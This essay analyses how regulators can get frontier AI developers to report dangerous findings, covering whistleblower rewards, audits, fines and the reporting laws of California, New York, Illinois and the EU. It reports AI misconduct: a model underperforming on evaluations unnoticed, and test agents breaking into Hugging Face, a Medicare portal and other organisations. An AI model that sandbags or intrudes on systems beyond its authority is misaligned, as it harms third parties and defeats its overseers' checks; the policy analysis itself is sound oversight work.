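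Legal protection reduces what an employee loses by reporting, so a smaller reward can make up for the loss. Suppose an engineer would lose $5 million in pay and shares by speaking up and thinks the case has an even chance of succeeding. If the engineer cares only about money, the reward for a successful case has to be at least $10 million. If the law protects the engineer's job and shares so that the loss falls to $1 million, a reward of $2 million is enough.

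*Fines, Leniency, and Rewards in Antitrust*, a laboratory experiment published in the RAND Journal of Economics, compared these tools. Fines without leniency reduced the number of cartels but raised cartel prices, because participants used the fines to punish each other. Leniency strengthened deterrence but made the surviving cartels more stable. When whistleblowers could earn rewards, prices fell to the competitive level. The whistleblowers were themselves cartel members, so the result is only indirect evidence about engineers reporting their employer.

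Rewards may lead developers to tell fewer people about a dangerous result. If only two employees know the result, *p* falls from 53 to 35 percent, and fewer people can notice that something is wrong. A reward based on the size of the fine could also tempt an employee to wait while the problem grows. A regulator could discourage waiting by paying more for early evidence. It could also withdraw leniency from the developer once an employee has come forward, which would give the developer a reason to report first.

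### Competitors as a source of information

*Regulating an Innovative Industry* (Callander and Li, 2024) finds that competition can make it harder for a regulator to get reliable information. A regulator therefore may not be able to rely on a developer's competitors to reveal its model's dangers, even though they understand the technology. In the paper's model, several firms have versions of a new technology, and the best version takes the whole market. An incumbent already dominates the existing market. The firms know how good each version is but the regulator does not, and the firms can offer only recommendations that the regulator can't check.

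If the incumbent is the only firm, the regulator can trust its recommendation, because the incumbent wants the new technology only if it is better than the existing product. If there are competitors, the incumbent still never recommends a harmful technology, but it opposes a good one if another firm would win the new market. The competitors have nothing to lose in the existing market, so the one that would win the new market recommends approval whether or not its product is harmful, and the regulator learns nothing about quality from that recommendation.

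Suppose each firm's version has an even chance of being better than the existing product, and the regulator is so worried about harm that it refuses approval unless someone credible persuades it. With one firm, the regulator approves the technology half the time, exactly when the firm's version is better. With five firms, there is a 97 percent chance that the best version is an improvement, but the regulator approves it only 19 percent of the time. In the remaining cases, the incumbent either has no improvement to recommend or would lose the market if the technology were approved.

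For dangerous AI, approving a harmful product is the more worrying error. If there are enough competitors, a regulator that is less afraid of harm will approve by default. It then has to ignore an incumbent's warning about a competitor's product, because the incumbent would give the same warning about a harmless product that threatened its business. The regulator can therefore approve a harmful product even after an incumbent that knows about the danger has reported it.

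This result depends on Callander and Li's assumption that firms with nothing to gain from lobbying stay silent. Without it, three or more firms could also reach an equilibrium in which all of them tell the truth, and the regulator could spot any single firm that lied. A legal duty to answer the regulator's questions might make this truthful outcome more plausible.

As one remedy, Callander and Li consider giving the incumbent a temporary monopoly on the new technology, so that it has less reason to hide the technology's benefits. The monopoly may have to be long. If the incumbent earns 6 a year from the existing product and could earn 10 from the new one until a competitor displaced it, and it values each year's profit at 90 percent of the previous year's, the monopoly has to last nine years. That seems a lot to grant in return for honest advice about frontier AI.

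The model does not apply to hard evidence, such as a test that the regulator can repeat, so competitors may still be useful if they can show the regulator how to reproduce a dangerous capability. Unverified reports are much less valuable, and Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that such reports cannot improve the worst-case guarantee.

### Which reports should the regulator check?

Checking everything would be expensive, but a regulator can choose its checks so that developers have little reason to lie. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) studies this problem for a firm that raises money for a project and is the only one who sees what the project earns, unless someone pays for an audit. Without an audit, the firm has to pay investors the same fixed amount whatever it reports, because otherwise it would claim whichever earnings led to the lowest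 payment. It asks for an audit only if the reduced payment plus the cost of the audit is less than the fixed amount. This arrangement resembles an ordinary loan, where the firm repays a fixed sum unless it declares bankruptcy and lets outsiders examine its accounts.

For AI, this suggests inspecting developers that ask for reduced safeguards. Suppose full safeguards cost $40 million and reduced safeguards, which are enough for a mild model, cost $15 million. A developer that wants the reduced safeguards must pay $5 million for an inspection. If its model is mild, it pays $20 million instead of $40 million, so it asks for the inspection. If its model is dangerous, the inspection would reveal this, so it accepts the full safeguards. The regulator doesn't have to inspect developers that accept the full safeguards, if those safeguards are adequate for the most dangerous models.

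Townsend also showed that auditing a random share of the firms that claim a bad result can be better than auditing all of them. In the AI example, suppose a developer caught making a false claim must pay for the inspection and the full safeguards, plus a fine of $70 million. A false claim then costs $115 million if the regulator inspects it and $15 million if it does not. If the regulator inspects one claim in four at random, a false claim costs $40 million on average, which is what an honest developer with a dangerous model pays, so the regulator does not need to inspect every claim.

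This calculation assumes, as Townsend does, that an inspection always reveals the truth. If inspections miss half of the dangerous models, the regulator has to inspect 48 percent of claims instead of 25 percent. More inspections won't help if a model can underperform unnoticed every time, as Astra could when told to. Inspectors would then need other evidence, such as training records or access to a version of the model that doesn't underperform.

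### Who should choose and pay the evaluator?

A regulator that lacks the expertise to inspect models can rely on outside evaluators, but an evaluator that depends on developers for work has a reason to please them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a field experiment that shows how serious this problem can be. It covered 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where independent auditors had to measure each plant's pollution every year. The plants chose and paid their own auditors, and they often paid less for an audit than proper pollution readings would have cost, so some auditors had presumably taken no readings at all.

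The researchers randomly chose half of the plants for a new system with four changes:

- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random;
- a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, which was high enough to cover the real cost of the work;
- a technical agency made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings;
- in the second year, auditors' pay depended partly on how accurate their readings were.

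Under the old system, 29 percent of audits falsely reported that pollution was below the legal limit. Many of the reported readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention. The new system reduced these false reports by 80 percent. Auditors who worked under both systems were more honest under the new one, which suggests the incentives mattered more than the choice of auditors. Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants, where the regulator's penalties were harshest.

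Under Gujarat's existing rules, an auditor could not work for the same plant for more than three years in a row and could lose its licence for inaccurate reports. False reporting was still widespread when plants chose and paid their auditors. The researchers introduced the four changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed, though there is some other evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped.

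Under a similar system for AI, developers would pay a fee into a common fund and the regulator would assign evaluators. This would be harder than in Gujarat because few organisations have the necessary skills, and developers would worry about evaluators carrying secrets from one company to another. It also isn't clear that current evaluators are biased. Irregular's results for Astra were less alarming than OpenAI's own, but this could reflect differences between the tests.

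Accuracy is also harder to reward when evaluators are measuring dangerous capabilities rather than pollution. A second pollution reading shows whether the first was roughly right. If a second team gets a higher score from an AI model, the first team may have been dishonest, or the second may have been better at bringing out what the model can do. A regulator could pay evaluators extra for dangers they can demonstrate, since others can check a working attack. But it can't reward them in the same way for finding nothing, because a failed attack doesn't prove the model is safe.

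### Making reports cheaper for the developer

A regulator can also encourage reporting by lowering *G*. Part of this cost comes from delays and restrictions that protect the public, but part comes from leaks, bad publicity and lawsuits. Suppose $200 million of the $500 million comes from leaks and bad publicity. A confidential channel that prevents these would lower the required fine from $2.5 billion to $1.5 billion without weakening any safety measure.

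Kolt and colleagues suggest that developers could send some sensitive information only to particular government bodies. For example, a cybersecurity agency might receive details of a model's hacking abilities, and a biosecurity agency details of its knowledge of pathogens. Reports to competitors and outside experts could leave out the developer's name, although readers might guess it from the tests described.

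Kolt and colleagues cite aviation's well-established reporting practices. Anonymity works best when many operators report many minor problems. With only five frontier developers, competitors could narrow the source of an anonymous report to at most five developers, and often fewer, because the models differ in ability. Even so, near-misses at AI companies may be common enough for developers to learn from each other. Regulators can use confidential reports alongside inspections, and Kolt and colleagues note that aviation regulators also have broad powers to inspect new aircraft technology.

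Kolt and colleagues propose a safe harbour, a protection from liability, modelled on existing ones in environmental and financial regulation. If a report would lead to $100 million in extra legal claims, the safe harbour saves the developer that amount and lowers the fine needed to make reporting its best choice by $500 million.

A safe harbour can go too far if it also protects the developer from liability for harm its model causes. In the earlier example, the developer continues only when it is more than 67 percent sure the technology is safe, because it would lose 20 if the technology were harmful. If reporting the danger freed it from that loss, it would continue however dangerous it thought the technology was. A narrower rule would stop people from using the report as grounds for a claim, but leave the developer liable for harm it could have prevented.

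### Two proposals for frontier AI

Kolt and colleagues combined several of these ideas in a framework that could start as a voluntary scheme and later become law. Only developers that contributed safety information would receive information from others, which would prevent companies from benefiting without taking part. At the time, a US executive order that is no longer in force required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but Kolt and colleagues noted that it did not say precisely what the reports had to contain.

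The main weakness of this arrangement is that it rewards developers for joining, whether or not they report honestly. A company could share its harmless results, leave out the worst one and still learn from everyone else. For a voluntary scheme, Kolt and colleagues propose that developers pay a deposit and get it back gradually if they take part in good faith. In a legal scheme, they would add penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting and let approved auditors help detect it.

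The advance payment works like a fine paid up front, so the developer could not avoid it by going bankrupt. It would have to be as large as the fine, $2.5 billion in the original example, and it would still depend on someone discovering the concealment. Companies seem unlikely to volunteer such a sum, especially as Kolt and colleagues expect them to hesitate unless their competitors also join. With frequent inspections, a smaller payment could be enough because concealment would be more likely to be detected.

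Another objection is that governments may not be able to understand the reports, act on them or keep them secret. Kolt and colleagues accept that building these abilities will take governments considerable time and talent, and propose funding the work. Until then, more detailed reports could increase the risk of leaks without leading to better decisions.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a system that relies less on government expertise. The government would authorise and oversee private organisations, which would certify developers that met a heightened standard of care. Developers could choose to take part, and those that did would be protected from tort claims (lawsuits for damages) when customers misused their models. Ball argues that a central regulator would struggle to keep up with frontier AI, and that several private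 organisations could try different approaches and compete.

Certification could cover the whole company, including models that only its staff use, which published test results may leave out. Ball also argues that companies risk breaking antitrust law if they share safety information directly with each other. A certifier or government body could act as an intermediary, which would also make it easier to exchange information as Kolt and colleagues describe.

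The strongest objection is that the proposal could weaken the developer's reasons for caution without adequately replacing them. Suppose lawsuits over misuse account for 15 of the 20 that the developer would lose if its technology turned out to be harmful. Certification would reduce the loss to 5, so the developer would continue whenever it was more than 33 percent sure that the technology was safe, instead of 67 percent. The certifier's standards would have to prevent the extra risk. Ball replies that developers must meet a higher standard to earn the protection, which covers only misuse by customers. The threat of lawsuits is also a weaker deterrent than it looks for disasters too large for the developer to pay for.

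The Gujarat experiment suggests another problem. If developers can choose their certifiers, the certifiers may compete by being lenient. Ball includes safeguards against such a "race to the bottom". Assigning certifiers at random would remove the incentive to be lenient, but also much of the competition that Ball wants. As a compromise, each developer could choose its certifier, and the government could pick other evaluators at random to repeat some of the tests. A certifier would lose its authorisation if it regularly missed dangers that those evaluators could demonstrate.

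## What must developers report today, and how promptly have they disclosed?

Lawmakers have so far used simpler measures than these proposals: a deadline, a confidential reporting channel, some protection for employees and a fine. California has had such a law since January 2026. Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027, and the EU has its own rules. All of them require developers to report certain accidents. Developers who find a dangerous capability in a test, before anything has gone wrong, have to report less and can usually do so later.

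### What counts as an incident

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It places extra duties on "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Every covered developer must report a "critical safety incident", which can take four forms:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that make the model work), or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
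- a catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Behaviour in a test designed to provoke such deception does not count.

The law counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident threatens to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to do more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evaded control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A cyberattack that cost a company $100 million would fall well below the damage threshold, so the developer would not have to report it unless it fitted another kind of reportable incident. Of the four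 kinds, only the last can occur before anyone has been harmed.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the Illinois law closely follows the definitions and thresholds in California's and New York's laws. The European list of reportable incidents is broader and, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, includes deaths, severe harm to health, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and major cybersecurity breaches.

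| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU (AI Act and Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Serious incident |
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours for the same imminent risks | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
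| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT, an office in the Department of Financial Services | State emergency agency and attorney general | European Commission and national authorities |
| Models used only internally | Risk summaries every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Risk summaries every three months | Regular risk summaries | Incident duties throughout a model's life; full report only before it goes on the market |
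| Confidentiality | Reports exempt from public records law | Secure portal; companies may redact what they publish | Certain reports exempt from public disclosure | Authorities must protect trade secrets |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for staff who handle these risks; anonymous internal channel | General state labour law | Protection and an internal channel | Protection under the Code |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

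The European column combines a law with a voluntary code. The AI Act requires the makers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Its Article 101 sets the fine. The Code of Practice describes one way to comply, and regulators will presume that a company following it complies with the Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists the shortest reporting deadlines as two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

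The reporting deadlines also start at different points. California's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident. New York's 72 hours can start earlier, when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Suppose an engineer sees alarming logs on a Monday and the company's lawyers take two weeks to conclude that the logs show a critical safety incident. In California, the company could argue that its report is due 29 days after the engineer saw the logs. In New York, it would probably be due that Thursday. If lives are in imminent danger, the developer must also alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. This alert does not replace the report to the state, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y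 Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026).

California's AI law gives whistleblowers strong protection, but only if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. If one of these employees shows that speaking up contributed to their dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. Other employees can report violations under California's general whistleblower law, but a dangerous capability may not break any law.

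If only two of the five employees in the earlier example had the special protection, and the other three stayed silent because they lacked it, the chance of detection would fall from 53 to 35 percent. SB 53 also offers no reward that could make up for a lost career.

### A dangerous test result is not an incident

Suppose a developer tests an unreleased model and finds that it can help a novice make a biological weapon, but nobody has been hurt and the model has not deceived anyone. Under SB 53 this is not a critical safety incident, so the developer does not have to report it within 15 days. The finding can still reach the government, but by slower routes.

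If the developer releases the model, it must publish a transparency report no later than the release. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and how much outside evaluators took part. It can redact trade secrets and security details, but must keep the full version for five years. The duty doesn't apply if the model stays inside the company, because it takes effect only at deployment, which the law defines as making a model available to a third party.

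A large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models every three months, unless it notifies the office in writing of another reasonable schedule. New York's regulator has set quarterly deadlines for similar summaries. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley, describes the final version of that state's act. Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) describes regular summaries in Illinois too. The state laws therefore cover internal models, but a quarterly summary could arrive long after a developer has started relying on a dangerous model.

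OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra on the night of 6 August and made an announcement the next day, which SB 53 does not appear to have required. The company could have waited to publish its assessment until rollout began on 3 September, and a quarterly summary of the risks from internal use could have followed as late as three months after the finding.

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. In Grossman's apple market, a ban on lying was enough to make the seller disclose everything, but the buyers knew that the seller had counted the apples. The state often won't know which tests a developer has run.

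The law partly addresses this by requiring each large developer to publish a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, handles incidents and manages internal models. The state can fine a company for not following its framework, so a published promise to run a test becomes a legal duty. But the developer writes the promise, so it can comply by promising a poor test and running it. It can also weaken the promise later, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

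Europe comes closer to the duty to test and disclose that did best in the earlier example. The AI Act requires evaluations, and companies that sign the Code must send the Commission's AI Office a report on a model before placing it on the market, as ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains. The report covers the model's characteristics and how the company assessed and reduced its risks. The AI Office should therefore learn about a dangerous capability before customers can use it. The protection is weaker for a model that never reaches the market. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Code's duties to track and report incidents apply throughout a model's life, but these duties concern accidents rather than test results.

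From 2028, Illinois will check companies' claims by requiring large developers to undergo annual independent third-party audits, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer must publish a summary of each audit within 30 days of receiving it. An annual audit can uncover a result the developer hid, but possibly not until months after the model's release.

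### How do the fines compare with the cost of reporting?

In the earlier example, where reporting led to a $500 million delay and the chance of detection was one in five, the fine had to be at least $2.5 billion to outweigh the cost of reporting. California's maximum fine is $1 million, or 1/2,500 of that. At the same chance of detection, a $1 million fine outweighs reporting costs only up to $200,000. New York and Illinois can fine developers up to $3 million for later violations, which outweighs reporting costs only up to $600,000.

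Even if the state caught every concealment, a $1 million fine under SB 53 would not deter a developer that could save $2 million by staying silent. The smallest company that counts as a large developer takes in $1 million about every 18 hours. A prosecutor could try to count a concealed incident, a misleading statement and a missing summary as separate violations, but it would take 2,500 violations to reach the fine needed for deterrence. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but SB 53's fines apply only to large ones.

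New York's law originally allowed fines ten times as large as it does now. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives the old limits as $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. With a one-in-five chance of detection, even the old maximum would have meant an expected fine of $6 million, which would outweigh only reporting costs below that amount.

The maximum European fine grows with a developer's annual turnover. At 3 percent, it is $600 million for a developer with $20 billion in turnover. With a one-in-five chance of detection, the expected fine is $120 million, which outweighs a reporting cost of up to that amount. If reporting would cause a delay costing $500 million, regulators would have to detect 83 percent of concealments to make the developer report. If the chance of detection stayed at one in five, the maximum fine would have to be $2.5 billion,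 which would require a turnover of about $83 billion.

| Maximum fine | Highest reporting cost it outweighs at a one-in-five chance of detection | Detection needed for a $500 million delay |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $200,000 | No rate is enough |
| $3 million | $600,000 | No rate is enough |
| $600 million (EU, turnover of $20 billion) | $120 million | 83% |

The state fines may be more effective than this comparison suggests, because a report does not necessarily cause a delay. SB 53 does not give the Office of Emergency Services the power to stop a model. The office reviews the report and may pass it to other parts of government, and the public cannot demand to see it. If reporting takes only some staff time and carries a small legal risk, a $1 million fine may be enough to make companies report. Companies also have other reasons to obey the law, including their reputation with customers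 and staff.

In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) see gathering evidence as the main purpose of SB 53. AI changes so quickly that detailed rules could lock in bad policy, so the law trusts companies to design their own safety practices and lets the government check their claims. This is a reasonable defence of a light law, but small fines may distort the evidence. A company has the least reason to hide incidents that it can report with little harm to itself, so the state may hear about those and miss the ones that would harm the company more. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues themselves say that California still has to ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents.

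Giving the state more power to act on reports could make developers even less willing to file them. If California could order an emergency shutdown based on a report but kept the $1 million fine, a developer with an alarming incident would have far more to lose by reporting it. Fines and the chance of detection would have to rise along with the state's powers.

### First filings, enforcement and amendments

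SB 53 had been in force for eleven months by early December 2026, but no incident report or penalty under it appears to have become public. This is little evidence of whether companies comply, because they could have reported incidents without outsiders knowing. *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, a page from the state's emergency office, Cal OES, directs developers to a confidential portal, and the office does not have to publish its first anonymised summary until 2027.

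New York is still preparing to implement its RAISE Act. It opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, and large developers must register by 1 January. On 17 November the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). In Illinois, the governor signed SB 315 on 6 July, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The first anonymised public summary was expected in 2028, according to Hoodline's *Illinois Puts Big AI on the Hot Seat* (2026), which described the bill before he signed it.

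New York lawmakers already want to go further. PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations* describes a bill, RAISE Act 2.0, that would fine developers up to $1 million a day for a first violation and $3 million a day for later ones. Daily fines would penalise long concealment much more than a short delay, but at the lower rate a violation would have to last 2,500 days, nearly seven years, before the fine reached $2.5 billion. The bill would also require annual outside audits and make a senior officer certify the company's filings. Certification could deter concealment more than the fine if the officer faced personal consequences for a false certificate.

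California has made most of its changes through laws other than SB 53. Two new ones, SB 813 and AB 1405, aim to improve outside checks. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems for safety, similar to the certifiers in Ball's proposal. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and transparency. Neither law adds to the test results that developers must report, but competent auditors could make unreported results harder to hide.

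OpenAI and Anthropic have asked for wider reporting. *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reports that OpenAI called for amendments to SB 53 in August. After California's governor ordered a review in September, both companies proposed reporting cases in which models bypass safeguards or exceed the authority their users gave them. *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ* (2026), published by the Russian technology site iXBT, summarises their letters. Anthropic also proposed risk reports at least every six months, which would cover internal models that are much more capable than public ones. It wants a state-run fund to pay outside evaluators, much as the central fund in the Gujarat experiment did.

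The governor released the resulting recommendations on 18 November. They include wider incident reporting and independent testing throughout training and deployment. Varona (2026), in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*, describes them as recommendations for legislation, so they do not bind developers yet.

Developers face no comparable federal duty. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord has no legal force, so it adds nothing to the expected fine, though an auditor might make concealment harder.

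A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would require developers to report within 72 hours. Three of its four reporting triggers do not require any harm, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong. The bill would therefore cover more near-misses than the state laws do.

### The Australian Medicare breach

The most detailed disclosure record of 2026 concerns an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself over many steps. In an internal test, OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending. The agent broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved some non-public files, but OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records.

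Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs much of what happened next from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* dates the discovery to 11 August, and Information Age reports that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, Australian time.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
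|---|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 11 August | OpenAI finds the breach while reviewing past activity | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia | 84 |
| 11 September | Agency staff notice the email | 85 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability and alerts Australia's signals intelligence agency | 89 |
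| 16 September | OpenAI publishes six reports on misbehaving models, but not this one | 90 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office has learned of the breach | 93 |
| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details | 96 |

The agency first learned of the breach from OpenAI, and the Australian government told the public in late September. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), a blog post that relays OpenAI's account, says the company found the breach during a review of old training and evaluation activity, prompted by its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July. Information Age reports that the review covered billions of runs.

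OpenAI said it spent the 30 days between discovery and notice "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. It later said that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The September reports omitted the case, but OpenAI had emailed the agency six days earlier. According to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, the company's reporting framework uses a slower process for cases affecting third parties, for security reasons.

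SB 53 probably did not require a report. The known harm was far below the catastrophic threshold, nobody was injured, and the published accounts describe the agent getting around the Australian agency's restrictions rather than deceiving OpenAI. The wider reporting that OpenAI and Anthropic proposed in October would cover a case like this, because the agent went beyond what OpenAI had authorised. Australia had no dedicated AI safety law, but its government set up a taskforce to examine, among other things, whether anyone had committed an offence.

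If the breach had been reportable in California, the deadline would have been 26 August, 15 days before OpenAI's email. A 72-hour rule would have made it 14 August. But under SB 53 the report would have gone to California's emergency office, which may share reports with the federal government but has no duty to warn a victim abroad.

### Hugging Face, Anthropic and Google

In the Hugging Face case, the victim spoke first. Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets that other developers use. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and press coverage by Fortune give this sequence:

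- From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI agents that were taking part in an evaluation broke into Hugging Face's systems.
- On 16 July, Hugging Face announced the breach.
- On 20 July, OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried out the attack.
- On 26 August, OpenAI and two outside research organisations published detailed reports.

ITPro dates OpenAI's public admission to July, so it came at most 11 days after the company traced the attack. OpenAI did not know that its agents were responsible when Hugging Face made its announcement, and nothing in this sequence suggests that the company hid what it knew.

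A legal duty to report is more plausible here than in the Medicare case. The agents broke out of a closed test environment, which is one of the developer's controls. SB 53 would apply if they deceived OpenAI to do so and the way they did it showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The exception for tests might not help OpenAI, because it covers only evaluations designed to provoke such deception. If the law applied, a report was due by 4 August. OpenAI may have filed one, but such reports are confidential.

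On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The earliest case dated back to April, at least three months before the disclosure. The announcement came two weeks after Hugging Face's, and that incident may have prompted Anthropic to search for its own, but the timing alone doesn't prove it. As with the Medicare breach, SB 53 would require a report only if the models had deceived Anthropic to escape its controls or had caused much greater harm. A model can reach a real target without deceiving anyone if a badly configured test leaves the way open.

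In September, Google confirmed events that had taken place in May. That gap of about four months is longer than OpenAI's 84 days in the Medicare case, but it does not show how long Google knew. A company could have the same gap whether it found an incident immediately and kept quiet or found it in September and disclosed it the next day.

### Late discovery and slow notice

The Medicare dates let us separate these two explanations. For the first 54 of the 84 days, OpenAI had apparently not discovered the breach. For the other 30, it knew but had not told the agency. A shorter deadline could have reduced only those 30 days, so even under the 72-hour rule the Australian government would have remained uninformed for 57 days.

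The 30-day delay was slow notice rather than successful concealment, since OpenAI reported the breach without an obvious legal duty to do so and offered to brief the agency. But Services Australia could not fix the vulnerability until it knew about it. OpenAI could have sent a short warning in August and a full account later. SB 53 allows for this by letting developers amend a report when they learn more.

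The 54 days are harder to address with a deadline. A deadline that runs from discovery gives a company no reason to search its logs and may discourage searching, just as a duty to disclose can discourage testing. New York's "reasonable belief" standard stops a company from taking weeks to interpret what it has seen, but it doesn't help if nobody has looked. A regulator could require developers to close monitoring gaps like those OpenAI acknowledged in August and to review their logs within a fixed time. It could also run the deadline from when a reasonably careful developer would have found the incident, though the regulator and the company would then argue about what a careful developer would have noticed.

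These cases can't show how often developers conceal incidents, because an incident that stayed hidden would not be among them. They also can't be used to reliably estimate the chance of detection. They suggest that one public incident can lead to the discovery of others, since OpenAI found the Medicare breach only after the attack on Hugging Face prompted it to look back.

A 72-hour reporting deadline for developers would achieve much less if the government were then slow to pass on the warning. Services Australia checked its public inbox once a day, and the minister responsible for the public service said the inbox tended to attract hoaxes. After the email arrived, the news took another nine days to reach the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute.

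## How should the limit change as evidence arrives?

A fixed cap depends on what the regulator believed when it set the limit. Suppose society gains *l* from developing a technology to level *l* if the technology is safe, and loses *l* + 0.4*l*² if it is harmful. The highest possible level is 20. A regulator that is 80 percent sure the technology is safe sets the cap at 3.75, where society's expected payoff is highest. If the regulator later becomes certain that the technology is safe but keeps the same cap, society gives up more than four fifths of the possible benefit.

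### A cap that follows the regulator's evidence

Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive cap, which rises or falls with the regulator's own evidence. The regulator sets the cap by working out where it would stop if it ran the development itself, using only the evidence it has or expects to get. The developer may go up to that level without paying more for each step, but no further.

If the regulator expects no more evidence, the cap depends only on its current belief. At belief *p*, raising the cap slightly brings society an expected gain of *p* per unit and an expected loss of (1 − *p*)(1 + 0.8*l*) per unit. The regulator sets the cap where the two are equal.

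| Regulator's belief that the technology is safe | Cap |
|---|---|
| 50% or less | 0 |
| 70% | 1.7 |
| 80% | 3.75 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 95% or more | 20 |

A lower cap can't undo development that has already happened. If the developer has reached level 3 when the regulator's belief falls to 70 percent, the new cap only stops it from going further.

A regulator that expects more evidence should account for it when setting the limit. Suppose that reaching level 5 would produce a public result that raises the regulator's belief to 95 percent two times in three and lowers it to 50 percent otherwise. Society's expected payoff is 1.1 if development stops at 3.75, and 5 if it goes to level 5 and then continues to 20 only after good news. The regulator should therefore allow level 5, even though it would have stopped at 3.75 if there were nothing to learn. It should allow the extra development even if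 the result came only at level 9.

The developer may know more than the regulator at every point, either because it has run extra tests or because it sees the same evidence sooner. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the adaptive cap still gives the best worst-case guarantee. Their argument starts with a developer that knows exactly what the regulator knows. In that case, no rule can do better than a regulator that controls development directly, so no rule can guarantee a better outcome than that regulator would achieve. The adaptive cap guarantees an outcome at least that good. A developer that knows more can use its knowledge only to stop below the cap, and if it is pessimistic enough to stop, its information would make society want to stop too.

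In the 2024 version of their paper, Koh and Sanguanmoo let the regulator value the fee it collects, so the cap maximises the combined payoff of society and the developer. In their later versions, as in the numbers here, the cap maximises only society's payoff. Under either objective, the cap should respond only to the regulator's own beliefs.

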